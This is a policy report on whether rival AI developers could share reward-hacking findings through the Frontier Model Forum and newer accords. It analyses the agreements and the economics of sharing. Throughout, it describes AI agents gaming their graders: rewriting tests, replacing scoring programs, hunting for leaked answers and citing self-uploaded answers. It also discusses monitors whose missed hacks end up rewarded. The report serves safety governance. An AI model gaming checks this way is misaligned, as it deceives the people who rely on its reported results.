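# Sharing reward-hacking findings between AI developers through industry bodies

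## Reward hacking and the three ways to handle what a developer learns about it

Reward hacking means earning a high score in training or testing by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, without doing the task as intended. It is a persistent problem for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and each learns about it mostly from its own private training runs. Six of these companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) belong to the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body founded in 2023 that gives its members a confidential channel for sharing some kinds of safety information. It is an open question in AI governance whether rival developers could usefully pool their reward-hacking findings through such a body, instead of keeping them private or publishing them.

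### How training teaches a model to cheat

In reinforcement learning (RL), a developer has a model attempt a task many times, and a grader, which may be an ordinary program or a second model, scores each attempt. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring attempts. The task and the tools and files the model works with make up an environment. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI developers and environment start-ups for the research organisation Epoch AI, give the example of a code repository that contains a bug. The model can edit the files, and the grader runs tests that fail until the bug is fixed.

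Suppose a coding agent, meaning a model that can run commands and change files by itself, is told to make the tests pass in that repository, and the test files aren't locked. Its first attempts to fix the bug fail. On a later attempt, it opens a test file and rewrites the line that checks the result so that the test accepts any result. The tests pass and the attempt earns full marks, although the bug is still there. Because the grade depends only on the tests, training reinforces the edit just as it would have reinforced a real fix.

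Task difficulty matters because RL learns from the difference between good and bad attempts, so a model learns nothing from a task on which every attempt fails. If the honest attempts all fail and one dishonest attempt passes, the model learns only to repeat the dishonest one. This is an inference from how RL works, but it fits the results in *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026). Gui gave coding models 20 hard repair tasks from three large open-source projects, in an environment with no network access and no trace of the answers. Nearly every model still looked for the answers, usually after an honest effort had stalled. They searched the project's version history first, then the raw storage beneath it, then the whole disk. Gui attributes this to training environments that did leak answers, where the models learned the shortcut. The experiment could not observe that training, so this is a conjecture,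 though a plausible one.

Other models have exploited the grader directly. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 replaced a scoring program with one that always returned a perfect score. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, then asked o3 ten times whether another of its hacking plans, fetching the correct answer from the scoring system's memory, matched the user's intention. It answered no every time, so a misunderstanding of the task does not explain that hack.

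Opportunities for reward hacking are common. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) used a model as judge, with human auditing, and found successful exploits in 22% of the tasks audited. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used public test of agents, 47 of the 89 environments had a successful exploit.

### What a developer holds after it finds a case

Say the developer notices the edited test. It now has, or can soon produce, six kinds of material that it might pass on:

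- a description of the pattern ("the agent rewrites the tests when it has permission to write to their folder");
- the flawed environment itself, with its files, instruction and grader;
- transcripts, the full records of the commands the agent ran and the reasoning it wrote down along the way;
- a detector, usually a program or a prompt for a second model, which reads transcripts and flags suspicious ones;
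- a training fix, such as locking the test files or having the grader run its own clean copy of them;
- the rate of the behaviour, meaning the share of attempts in which it occurs.

The environment is the hardest of these to share. Barber and Denain describe a growing, largely secretive market in which a single task commonly costs between $200 and $2,000, and exclusive rights to an environment cost four to five times as much as shared ones. Some developers build environments in-house partly to keep their training priorities confidential, since a collection of environments shows which skills a company wants its next model to have. If a start-up built the environment, the developer may not be free to share it. However, vendors also sell environments non-exclusively to several developers, which is a reason to share, because one company's flawed grader may well be in a rival's training run.

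Transcripts reveal much of the same information, because they show the task, the model's tools, and sometimes its private reasoning. A detector reveals much less, and other organizations can run it on their own data instead of sharing that data. METR wrote a classifier for signs of reward hacking in a model's reasoning and gave it to OpenAI, which ran it on a subset of 2,752 past queries and returned the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 chosen at random. METR could confirm that the classifier worked without seeing the rest, and it recommends this arrangement as a way for developers to offer outside assurance while limiting leaks of intellectual property.

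A developer gives up the least by sharing only a description of the pattern. During the RL experiments in *Gaia2* (2026), a paper on a benchmark for AI agents, an agent learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the model acting as judge and led it to accept wrong answers. The researchers added a check on the style of the output, and the trick stopped working. That description is enough for another developer to look for the same weakness, and it discloses almost nothing about anyone's commercial plans.

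Rates are sensitive for a different reason, because a high one is embarrassing. When the security company Gray Swan compared models in a set of test scenarios, the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. No company would volunteer a figure at the high end of that range. The training fix is the most awkward finding to share, for reasons explained after the options.

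### Secrecy, publication and the closed group

A developer can keep what it learns to itself. This protects its environments and its reputation, and it need not worry about how others will use the knowledge. Secrecy mainly harms everyone else, because other companies must rediscover the flaw in their own training runs and outsiders cannot judge how bad the problem is. Secrecy can also fail. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in September 2026 that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. The acknowledgement came a day after independent researchers published their own account, which counted roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. Agents that stray onto the open internet are not necessarily reward hacking, but developers face the same temptation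 to say nothing.

Publication reaches everyone, including academics, the start-ups that sell environments, and developers that no industry body would admit. It also lets people check the claims, and METR and Gui both released transcripts for that purpose. OpenAI has since adopted a framework for what it calls misalignment reports, and its first batch covered six incidents, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*. In one, an agent that had to supply a web citation for its answer uploaded the answer to the internet and cited that upload, which is at least closely related to reward hacking. OpenAI says it publishes these reports because decisions about the pace of AI development need evidence that people outside the companies can examine.

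When a developer publishes a finding, it has paid for the discovery and its rivals benefit, whether or not they ever share anything in return. A company that considers this will tend to publish its less valuable findings and withhold the valuable ones. Published transcripts of cheating might also enter the training data of later models and teach them to cheat. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lends this worry some indirect support, since it found that discussion of misaligned AI in the training text made the resulting models less aligned, but its experiments used synthetic documents and no reward-hacking transcripts.

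The remaining option is to pool findings within a closed group of developers under agreed rules of use. Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement of this general kind in March 2025, covering vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. A company might tell a few competitors under contract what it would not tell the public, and it can expect something in return. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Forum argues that voluntary channels suit near misses and early warning signs better than formal reports to an authority. Most cases of reward hacking in training would fall into those categories.

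According to the same document, the value of such a channel "erodes quickly" if members fear regulatory penalty, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. A closed group also excludes non-members and gives the public no way to check anything. No published description of the Forum's categories mentions reward hacking, and no public document shows that its members have exchanged findings about it there.

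A developer can handle each part of a finding differently. It could publish the pattern, share the detector with its peers and keep the environment private. Most of the difficulty would then be in deciding how to handle the fix.

### Why a fix is awkward to share

Locking the test files makes a model safer, because training no longer rewards it for tampering with them. It should also make the model a better programmer, because it can then score only by writing code that works. Most safety information does not bring both benefits. If one company tells another how to block a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards), the second company's product becomes harder to misuse but no more capable. Explaining how to repair a widely used kind of coding grader also helps a rival build a better coding model.

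*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, provides the most direct evidence. During RL on coding tasks, the team ran a monitor that read the full record of each attempt and looked for patterns such as searching for the original fix online, and it penalized attempts that matched. After each stretch of training, a reviewing model checked a sample of new attempts and added any new tricks to the list. The team then tested the model on three sets of real bug-fixing tasks, alongside one trained without the monitor. Averaged over the three sets, the model trained with the monitor passed 0.56% of tasks with the help of a flagged trick, compared with 28.57% for the other model, and passed 60.53% cleanly, compared with 40.22%.

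The two figures in each pair add up to the raw pass rate, which fell from about 69% to about 61%. A company that competes on headline benchmark scores would see the fix as a loss unless it also measured the cheating.

This experiment has a weakness too, because the monitor that penalised suspicious attempts during training also decided which passes counted as clean. METR had warned in 2025 that punishing a model for the hacks a monitor catches also rewards the hacks it misses, and that patching the exploit in the scoring is a more reliable fix. Some of the 20-point gain could therefore be cheating that the monitor did not recognise. A separate experiment by the Qwen team comes closer to repairing graders. The team removed training tasks whose instructions were unclear or whose tests did not match the instructions, and the model improved on two of three benchmarks and stayed level on the third.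 Conversely, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) induced reward hacking through biases in the grader, and the models that learned to exploit them did worse on benchmarks in their own subject than models with clean training.

A correction to training can both lower hacking and raise correctness, but it doesn't always do so. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a mathematical analysis in which a correction does both only under certain conditions. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that two patches that removed equally many grader errors led to models whose true accuracy differed by up to 38 percentage points. A repair can also reject honest solutions along with the hacks. The commercial value therefore lies in knowing which repair works, and a company gives away little by admitting that it made one.

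This fits badly with the Forum's rules, which let members use what they receive only for purposes that serve safety and security, such as informing "safety-specific model development practices". A locked test file plainly serves safety, but it also improves the product, and the published rules do not make clear whether this use is permitted.

The double benefit also gives developers their own reasons to fix graders without help from rivals, yet the problem has lasted. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both pointed to their RL environments as a source of their models' recent misconduct. Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking in RL becomes harder as models advance.

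Pooling findings is useful only if one developer's findings help another. Gui saw different companies' models run similar sequences of commands, which is encouraging. But the Qwen team had to keep extending its list of tricks as its own model improved, so one company's list may be out of date by the time another trains against it. It is also unclear whether rivals would share their best findings, since doing so strengthens a competitor's product, and whether a closed channel would achieve more than publication. The Qwen results are public, and they come from a company outside the Forum, which no arrangement among the Forum's six members would have included.

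## What the industry's agreements commit developers to share

The Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 agreement lets members share three kinds of information and restricts what recipients may do with it, but nothing the Forum has published suggests that members must share anything. Three arrangements date from the autumn of 2026: the White House Accord, a planned Standards Authority, and the Paris call. They concern companies' internal controls, common standards and warnings of serious incidents, so they would mostly not cover a flaw that a developer finds in an ordinary training run.

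### The Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum launched in July 2023 with a mandate to set up secure ways for companies and governments to share information about AI risks. According to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum spent the year before the agreement was signed working with its members' experts and lawyers on what they could share and what legal protections they needed. It also held some trial briefings on material that members were publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several ways to jailbreak models and OpenAI published reports on threats it had detected, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other firms. Every member had signed the agreement by the end of March 2025.

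The agreement covers three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws** that "may compromise the safety, security, or intended functionality" of frontier models. The Forum's examples are jailbreaks, adversarial inputs (inputs built to make a model misbehave), data poisoning (planting harmful material in a model's training data) and other attempts to get past a model's safeguards.
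- **Threats**, meaning efforts by someone to gain unauthorized access to a frontier model or to manipulate it. Examples are likely attackers, their methods, and the technical traces that give them away.
- **Capabilities of concern**, meaning things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm to society. Examples are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and "model autonomy".

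The agreement does not appear to be public, so outsiders know its terms only from the Frontier Model Forum's summaries. The Forum's standing page on information sharing repeats the three categories and lists three updates, none of which is the agreement.

Those summaries describe a permission to share. In a February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that the agreement "enables signatories to share". In June, the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, described it to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives as a "voluntary information sharing side agreement" (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). The word "side" suggests that the contract is separate from Forum membership, which would make it easier to admit other companies. The Forum has said it wants to do this, starting with a pilot for other frontier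 developers, but it has not announced any that have joined.

The Forum has said little about the legal and technical arrangements except that they are supposed to keep exchanges secure and confidential, protect intellectual property and ensure compliance with antitrust law. It has not explained whether a member can submit a finding anonymously, who inside a receiving company may read it, who settles disputes about its use, or what happens to a member that breaks the rules. Anonymity and access matter a good deal for reward hacking. A company whose models cheat at an embarrassing rate would want anonymity, and the people who could act on a finding, those who build training environments, are also the staff a rival would least like to inform.

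The Frontier Model Forum keeps this channel separate from formal reporting to governments. In slides for a May 2026 workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, the Forum stated that it plays no part in mandatory incident reporting. In an issue brief from the same week, it warned that companies would hold back information if sharing it triggered a legal duty to report.

### What a member may do with what it receives

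The Frontier Model Forum first set out the nine permitted uses in that issue brief. Recipients may not use the information for anything else.

| Permitted use | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Better systems for spotting threats and profiling the people behind them |
| Safe development of models | Development practices specific to safety, including artificial training data that closes known safety gaps |
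| Incident response | Plans and countermeasures prepared before a safety or security incident |
| Model evaluations | Safety and security tests, including automated benchmarks and simulated attacks |
| Safeguards | Defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Research that promotes responsible development and makes independent evaluation possible |
| Safety guidance development | Internal policies and compliance procedures directly related to safety and security |
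| Monitoring and detection systems | Systems that detect anomalous behaviour, unauthorized access or possible misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Finding and repairing weaknesses in the company's own systems |

Eight of the nine descriptions include an explicit limit, such as "for safety and security purposes only". The description of safety research has no such limit and is the only one that mentions evaluating capabilities, so safety research is probably the widest of the nine uses. A member that wanted to study a shared finding before knowing what it would do with the results would most naturally rely on this entry.

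The Forum explains the narrow scope as a practical choice. Focusing on a small set of well-defined risks lets it bring together the teams that build defences against them, and those teams keep taking part because what they receive is useful. This is a reasonable theory, but it has a drawback for findings about other risks. The resources the Forum has described so far concern biology and cybersecurity, and the specialists who work on those problems are unlikely to be the engineers who write graders for coding tasks. A finding about an unlocked test file could therefore meet every rule and still reach nobody who could use it. This is an inference, since the Forum does not publish who attends.

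### What members have exchanged

The Frontier Model Forum reported in February 2026 that members had shared information covered by the agreement, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks, and "enhanced safety protocols". It said this had helped them make their models safer and more secure. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance on biology and cybersecurity prompts that could have legitimate or harmful uses, along with datasets for testing models on them. In May it said the first year had brought "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

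These claims are hard to weigh. The Forum doesn't say how many reports were shared, name the firms that contributed, or describe a case in which one company's finding changed another company's model. It is also the only source for the claims and has an interest in showing that its channel works. Its description would fit either one large exchange of jailbreaks or a steady flow of warnings every week. The mention of protocols does suggest that members have exchanged some remedies as well as problems. It is the nearest thing in the public record to sharing a training fix, although the phrase could cover almost anything.

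One comparison is adversarial distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of another company's stronger model, on a large scale and against the provider's terms. Meserole told Congress that this transfers the stronger model's capabilities but not its safeguards, and he cited accounts of the problem that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each given in February 2026. He asked for clearer guidance on what companies may tell each other under antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. He did not say that members had pooled evidence about distillation through the Forum.

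Distillation does commercial harm to the company whose model is copied, and Meserole still treated it as a security matter. That suggests the Forum doesn't regard a subject as off limits merely because money is involved. But its willingness to discuss distillation is weak evidence that members would tell each other how to repair graders, because warning about a copier hurts an outsider, while sharing a repair strengthens a direct competitor.

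### Would the agreement cover an agent that edits its tests?

The developer of the coding agent from the previous section, which rewrote a test to accept any result, might want to tell the other members what happened. The Forum has not published a view on such a case, so what follows is an interpretation of its summaries. The unpublished contract may settle some of the doubts.

The first category looks the most promising. The unlocked test file is an exploitable flaw, and a model that trains on it learns to fake repairs, which its developer did not intend. The flaw is in the environment and not in the model, but the Forum's own examples include data poisoning, where the defect is also in the training material and the damage appears in the model.

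The same examples also give a reason to exclude the case. Jailbreaks, adversarial inputs and data poisoning all involve somebody attacking a model, and the list ends with "other attempts to bypass model safeguards". Nobody attacked the coding agent, which found the flaw during its own training and had no safeguard to bypass because nobody had locked the file. The Forum says only that the category "may include" these examples, so they don't rule the case out, but a cautious lawyer at a member company would notice that none of them resembles it.

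The case then depends mostly on the phrase "intended functionality", whose limits are unclear. A model that is bad at arithmetic also fails to function as intended. If the phrase covered every such failing, members could share ordinary quality problems through the channel. That can't be what the Forum wants, since in 2025 it described the sharing as narrowly scoped and meant for key risks to national security and public safety. Members would need a way to distinguish cheating from incompetence. One possible test is whether the model acts against an instruction it has understood, as o3 did when it planned a hack but told METR, ten times out of ten, that the hack was not what the user wanted. That test seems workable, but the Forum's summaries don't include it.

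The first category is also hard to apply if the developer catches the edits early, throws away the affected training and locks the files, so that no released model ever cheats. In the 2025 announcement and the May 2026 brief, the category covers flaws that "may compromise" a model, which would include this near miss, but in the February 2026 update it covers flaws "that compromise" a model, which might not. The Forum probably didn't intend a difference. The wider wording is the better guide because the brief is later than the update, and in it the Forum recommends voluntary channels for near misses.

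The second category doesn't fit, because no outsider is trying to get into the model or manipulate it. The third is harder to judge because it includes "model autonomy", which the Forum doesn't define. If the term means a model's ability to act for long periods without supervision, editing a test file shows very little of it, and certainly not enough to cause large-scale harm. It is also unclear whether the category covers what a model tends to do or only what it can do. Nearly any coding model can edit a file, so the finding here is that the agent chose to. The third category would plainly cover an agent that broke into another company's server to find the correct solution, because that would show an offensive hacking capability as well as a tendency to cheat. The agreement therefore seems to cover the worst cases of reward hacking more clearly than the common ones, although the common ones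 are where a developer could still fix the training before anything serious happened.

If the members accept the case under the first category, what a recipient may then do depends on the kind of material it receives.

A detector is the easiest finding to fit within the permitted uses, which expressly include systems that detect anomalous behaviour. A description of the pattern is nearly as easy, because a recipient could use it to design a safety evaluation in which its own model gets a hard repair task and an unlocked test file. Transcripts could serve the same purpose, and a company could also use them to write artificial training examples in which the agent admits that it can't fix the bug. The Forum's entry on safe development allows data of that kind if it addresses a "known safety gap". The rate of the behaviour would help a recipient judge whether its own figure is unusual, which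 could come under either research or internal guidance.

The environment itself is a harder case. A recipient could test its model in the flawed environment, but repairing the grader and then training the model there to fix bugs would use a rival's property to improve the recipient's coding product, which none of the nine uses covers. Yet testing and training are technically similar. Both involve running the same tasks and scoring the same attempts, but in training the scores also change the model.

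The training fix could come under either of two entries. "Safe development of models" covers practices specific to safety, and locking the test file is not specific to safety if it also makes the model a better programmer. "Vulnerability assessments" may suit the fix better, because it covers repairing weaknesses in a company's own systems, and the training setup is one of those systems. This entry is limited to assessments relevant to safety and security, but an assessment can be relevant to safety and also have commercial benefits.

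Under both entries, it is unclear whether the rules restrict the recipient's purpose or the effect of its actions. If they restrict purpose, a company may lock its test files to stop the cheating and keep the gain in coding ability as a by-product. If they restrict effects, it may not use the fix at all, and the exchange would be nearly pointless. The Forum's repeated phrase "for safety and security purposes" supports the first reading. But a test of purpose is very hard to police, because an engineer who wanted a safer model and one who wanted a better model would make the same change to the same file.

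The Forum could settle most of this with a few sentences naming reward hacking as an example in the first category and stating that a member may apply a correction to training even when it also improves performance. Members may not want the second statement, since it would confirm that they are improving one another's products.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company that trains or deploys frontier models is to put four layers of control in place. Technical controls monitor the model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them independently, and a board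 committee oversees all of this.

Reward hacking fits the Accord's wording better than the Forum's. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the signatories accept that every developer should have controls "to ensure that their technology behaves as intended", and the monitoring extends to training. An agent that edits its tests is not behaving as intended, whether or not an attacker was involved.

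Under the Accord, a company that finds the edited test tells its own internal team, its auditor and its board. The only clause that involves rivals commits the companies to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for safety. Those meetings could still help, because a company could propose a best practice such as "Have the grader run its own clean copy of the tests" without admitting that its own model had ever cheated. Rivals would then learn the fix but not the incident behind it, how often the model cheated, the transcripts or the environment. Their engineers might need more than that, because a one-sentence rule doesn't show which repairs fail. The later section on the law covers whether competitors can hold such meetings without antitrust trouble.

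Auditors could also help spread findings between developers. An auditor that worked for several developers would see the same reward hack more than once and could warn its clients in general terms. But Business Standard notes that the Accord establishes neither a common auditor nor a single method of testing, so each company may hire its own auditor and require it to keep its findings confidential.

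The Accord has no legal force. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories left open whether its measures could later become law. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Both companies belong to the Forum, while Nvidia and xAI, which did sign, do not. The Accord's regular meetings and the Forum's channel would therefore have four companies in common.

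### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own standards body, with no government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. The body's tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. When the article appeared in late September 2026, the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

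*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises the reporting for The Next Web, which said it had not verified the reports independently. The body's standards would cover pre-release model tests, safety incident reports and the certification of outside auditors. The three companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order to create a federal body failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

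The companies reportedly behind the plan for a Standards Authority are said to have modelled it on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA is supervised by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. US law obliges firms that sell securities to the public to join FINRA, so a member that dislikes a ruling can't simply leave and carry on trading. A developer apparently could leave the Standards Authority and carry on working, and the reports don't describe any power to enforce its rules. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI are not among the companies reported to be behind the plan, though they might join later.

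If the body is created, its standards for incident reports would matter most for reward hacking, and their effect would depend on how they define an incident. In its May brief, the Forum advised defining reportable events precisely and tying them to concrete thresholds of harm, so that trivial reports don't bury serious ones. That is sensible for reports to a regulator, but it would almost certainly exclude an edited test file in a training run. The testing standards might do more. If every developer had to run its new model through a shared set of tasks with deliberately weak graders and report how often the model exploited them, rates of reward hacking would be comparable between companies without anyone having to volunteer a finding. Nothing in the reports indicates that the three companies are considering this.

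This plan is in some tension with the Forum's own advice. In June, Meserole urged policymakers to build on existing channels for sharing information instead of creating new ones. By September, three of the Forum's six members were reportedly setting up a new body, though its main purpose would be to write standards, not to exchange findings.

### The Paris call

The most recent of the four texts is the Paris call for AI safety and security, which French President Emmanuel Macron brought about at a meeting of about fifty participants on 9 November 2026. Six countries signed it: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026), citing the Canadian government's announcement, lists ten companies that signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI,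 Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society organisations also signed, and others may still join.

This is the only one of the three later texts in which companies promise to pass on warnings. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signatories promised to strengthen early warning and the notification of serious incidents, including cyber incidents and possible losses of control over AI systems, and to study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. dpa-AFX's *Macron trommelt internationale Akteure zusammen* (2026) reports that Macron said the aim was to improve how participants share such warnings. The published accounts do not specify who would receive a warning first, how quickly a company would have to give it, or whether one developer would hear what another had reported to a government.

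The main obstacle to sharing reward-hacking findings under the Paris call is its threshold. The call covers what Global News, a Canadian broadcaster, quotes as "serious cyber and AI control incidents". An agent that edits its own tests inside a sealed training environment has caused neither. The call would apply if the agent reached the open internet to find the answers or broke into a system that held them. A developer that did no more than the call asks would therefore not warn others about reward hacking until it had led to such an incident.

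Reward-hacking findings could also come out through other parts of the call. ABC Color reports that developers promised to inform the public about the known risks and limitations of their models and to let qualified independent experts evaluate them. The signatories also agreed to publish evaluation results that are not sensitive, using standard formats and a single public repository. If evaluators tested for reward hacking, the repository could include the rates they found, although a company might well argue that a high rate is sensitive. Governments intend to open confidential channels through which whistleblowers can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. An employee who believed that a company was hiding widespread cheating by its models could conceivably use one, but the report would go to a government, not to the company's competitors.

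Enforcement is as weak here as in the Accord. The French presidency's statement contains no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to the contents but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work". His criticism applies to all four arrangements, but it matters less for the Forum's. A few companies can exchange information voluntarily without a regulator if each expects something in return, but promising to report its own failures to governments usually brings a company only trouble.

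The governments of the United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta, as the Canadian technology site BetaKit points out. Amazon and xAI are also missing from the published list. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone attended the meeting, but dpa-AFX does not list any of their countries as signatories. Global News counts Japan as an early endorser, which conflicts with the other lists.

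Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies in all four arrangements. Google is in three, Microsoft and Meta are in two, and Amazon is only in the Forum. No Chinese developer is in any of them.

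## Why rival developers would share or withhold, in theory

None of these arrangements appears to oblige a developer to tell its rivals about an ordinary reward hack, so developers will pool findings only if they expect to gain from it. Economists studied a similar problem in the early 2000s, when the US government was encouraging competing companies to warn one another about computer security breaches through industry bodies called Information Sharing and Analysis Centers. The economists' models differ on whether competitors will share, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how sharing a finding affects the business of the company that shares it.

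### Free riding

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that each choose how much to spend on security. Each firm also shares a fraction of what it learns, which lowers the other's risk of a breach. The model leaves out rivalry by assuming that a breach at one firm has no effect on the other's profits. Gordon and colleagues accepted that a firm might profit from a rival's breach, but they wanted to know whether problems with sharing would arise even without that motive.

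In a model of two firms, both benefit when a central body enforces sharing, because each can reach a given level of security for less money. But each also cuts its own spending and relies partly on the other's, which economists call free riding. In one numerical example, the firms spend a total of 18 without sharing and about 13 with it, although just under 15 would be best for the pair. If the firms can choose how much to share, they share nothing in the model. The more one firm shares, the less the other spends on finding things out for itself, and the less it has to offer in return.

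Gordon and colleagues cited a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified a sharing centre. That fits the prediction, but embarrassment, which is not in the model, would explain it just as well.

Free riding is probably a smaller problem for flawed graders than for computer security, because developers have their own commercial reason to keep repairing their graders. They are more tempted to free ride on work that has no commercial benefit, such as reading transcripts to estimate how often a model cheats.

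### Competition can encourage sharing or prevent it

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) models two competing firms that sell similar products. The firms first decide how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then set prices. A firm that shares loses some customers, because what it discloses may leak and frighten them. Sharing can also bring customers to the other firm, because buyers have more confidence in a company that learns from its competitors' mistakes.

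If sharing raises demand for the rival's product in this way, both firms share some information, but never all of it. If it lowers that demand, neither firm shares any. Gal-Or and Ghose also found that firms share more when their products are easier to substitute for each other, although one would expect close competitors to be the most secretive. This happens because a rival with more customers can raise its prices, which lets the firm that shared raise its own. Part of the reward for sharing therefore comes from customers paying higher prices, which is one reason such arrangements raise competition-law concerns.

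In theory, both firms have less reason to share information that lowers a rival's cost of serving each customer, because the rival can then cut its prices.

A repaired grader looks more like a cost saving, since the rival gets a better coding model for the same money. Frontier developers also compete on capability at least as much as on price, so the sharer can't count on its rival's success to push prices up. A warning that prevents a rival's agent from causing a public scandal looks more like the case in which sharing raises confidence in all developers. One message can have both effects, because a rival that hears that agents rewrite unlocked test files will know to lock them.

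### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Two developers each have a finding that the other lacks. Receiving the rival's finding is worth 8. Sharing one's own subtracts 2 for staff review and exposure, and another 5 for business lost because the rival improves. If both share, each gets 8 − 2 − 5 = 1. The table shows one developer's payoff in this starting case and in two variations explained below.

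| Outcome | Starting case | Competitive loss cut from 5 to 1 | Loss of 8 from a rival's incident added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both share | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Both withhold | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| It shares and the rival withholds | −7 | −3 | −7 |
| It withholds and the rival shares | 8 | 8 | 0 |

In the starting case, each developer does better by withholding, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual sharing to mutual silence. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements*, Naghizadeh and Liu (2016) describe security sharing among any number of firms the same way. They argue that firms can escape the dilemma if they interact repeatedly, because a firm that withholds now risks losing its partners' cooperation later.

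Suppose the two developers exchange findings round after round, and all sharing ends once either is caught withholding. A developer that withholds gets 8 once and nothing afterwards, while one that keeps sharing gets 1 every round. Let δ be the weight a developer gives next round's payoff relative to this round's. Sharing for ever is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, or 1/(1 − δ), which is at least 8 only if δ is at least 0.875.

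That condition should be easier to meet with frequent small exchanges than with an annual summit. With monthly rounds, a developer could value a payoff a year away at only a fifth of the same payoff today and still cooperate. With yearly rounds, it would have to value that payoff at seven-eighths. But δ also depends on whether the developer expects another round. A company that thinks it will soon be too far ahead to need the others has a low δ even if it is otherwise patient.

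Cutting the competitive loss from 5 to 1 raises the payoff from mutual sharing to 5 per round and lowers the threshold for δ from 7/8 to 3/8 (0.375). In this example, the threshold is the total cost of sharing divided by the value of what a developer receives.

Meeting the threshold doesn't guarantee cooperation. If each developer expects the other to withhold, neither wants to share and get −7, so both may withhold indefinitely unless one goes first. Gal-Or and Ghose found that when one firm commits to sharing before the other decides, both usually share more and earn more than when they choose at the same time.

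### When a rival's incident hurts everyone

So far a developer has had no reason to care whether its rival has a public incident. Suppose instead that a developer that doesn't receive the finding will have one, and that the other developer loses an amount L as a result. For example, customers might become wary of every company's agents, or a government might tighten the rules for the whole industry. The harm to the company that has the incident is already part of the 8. A developer now loses L by withholding and 7 by sharing, so if L is greater than 7, sharing is better whatever the rival does. The last column of the table shows this for an L of 8.

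A loss L below 7 also helps, because it lowers the threshold for δ to (7 − L)/8. An L of 4 lowers it to 0.375, just as cutting the competitive loss did.

However, 7 is a high value for L, because L is an average over what might happen. If the finding lowers the rival's chance of a public incident by ten percentage points, the other developer must lose more than 70 from an incident before L passes 7. A loss that large is implausible when a model edits a test file in a sealed training environment, but much less so when an agent breaks into other companies' servers. Nuclear operators come closest to a high L, since each has a stake in the safety of every plant. L might be negative if customers leave the company that had the incident for its competitor, which is the motive that Gordon and colleagues set aside.

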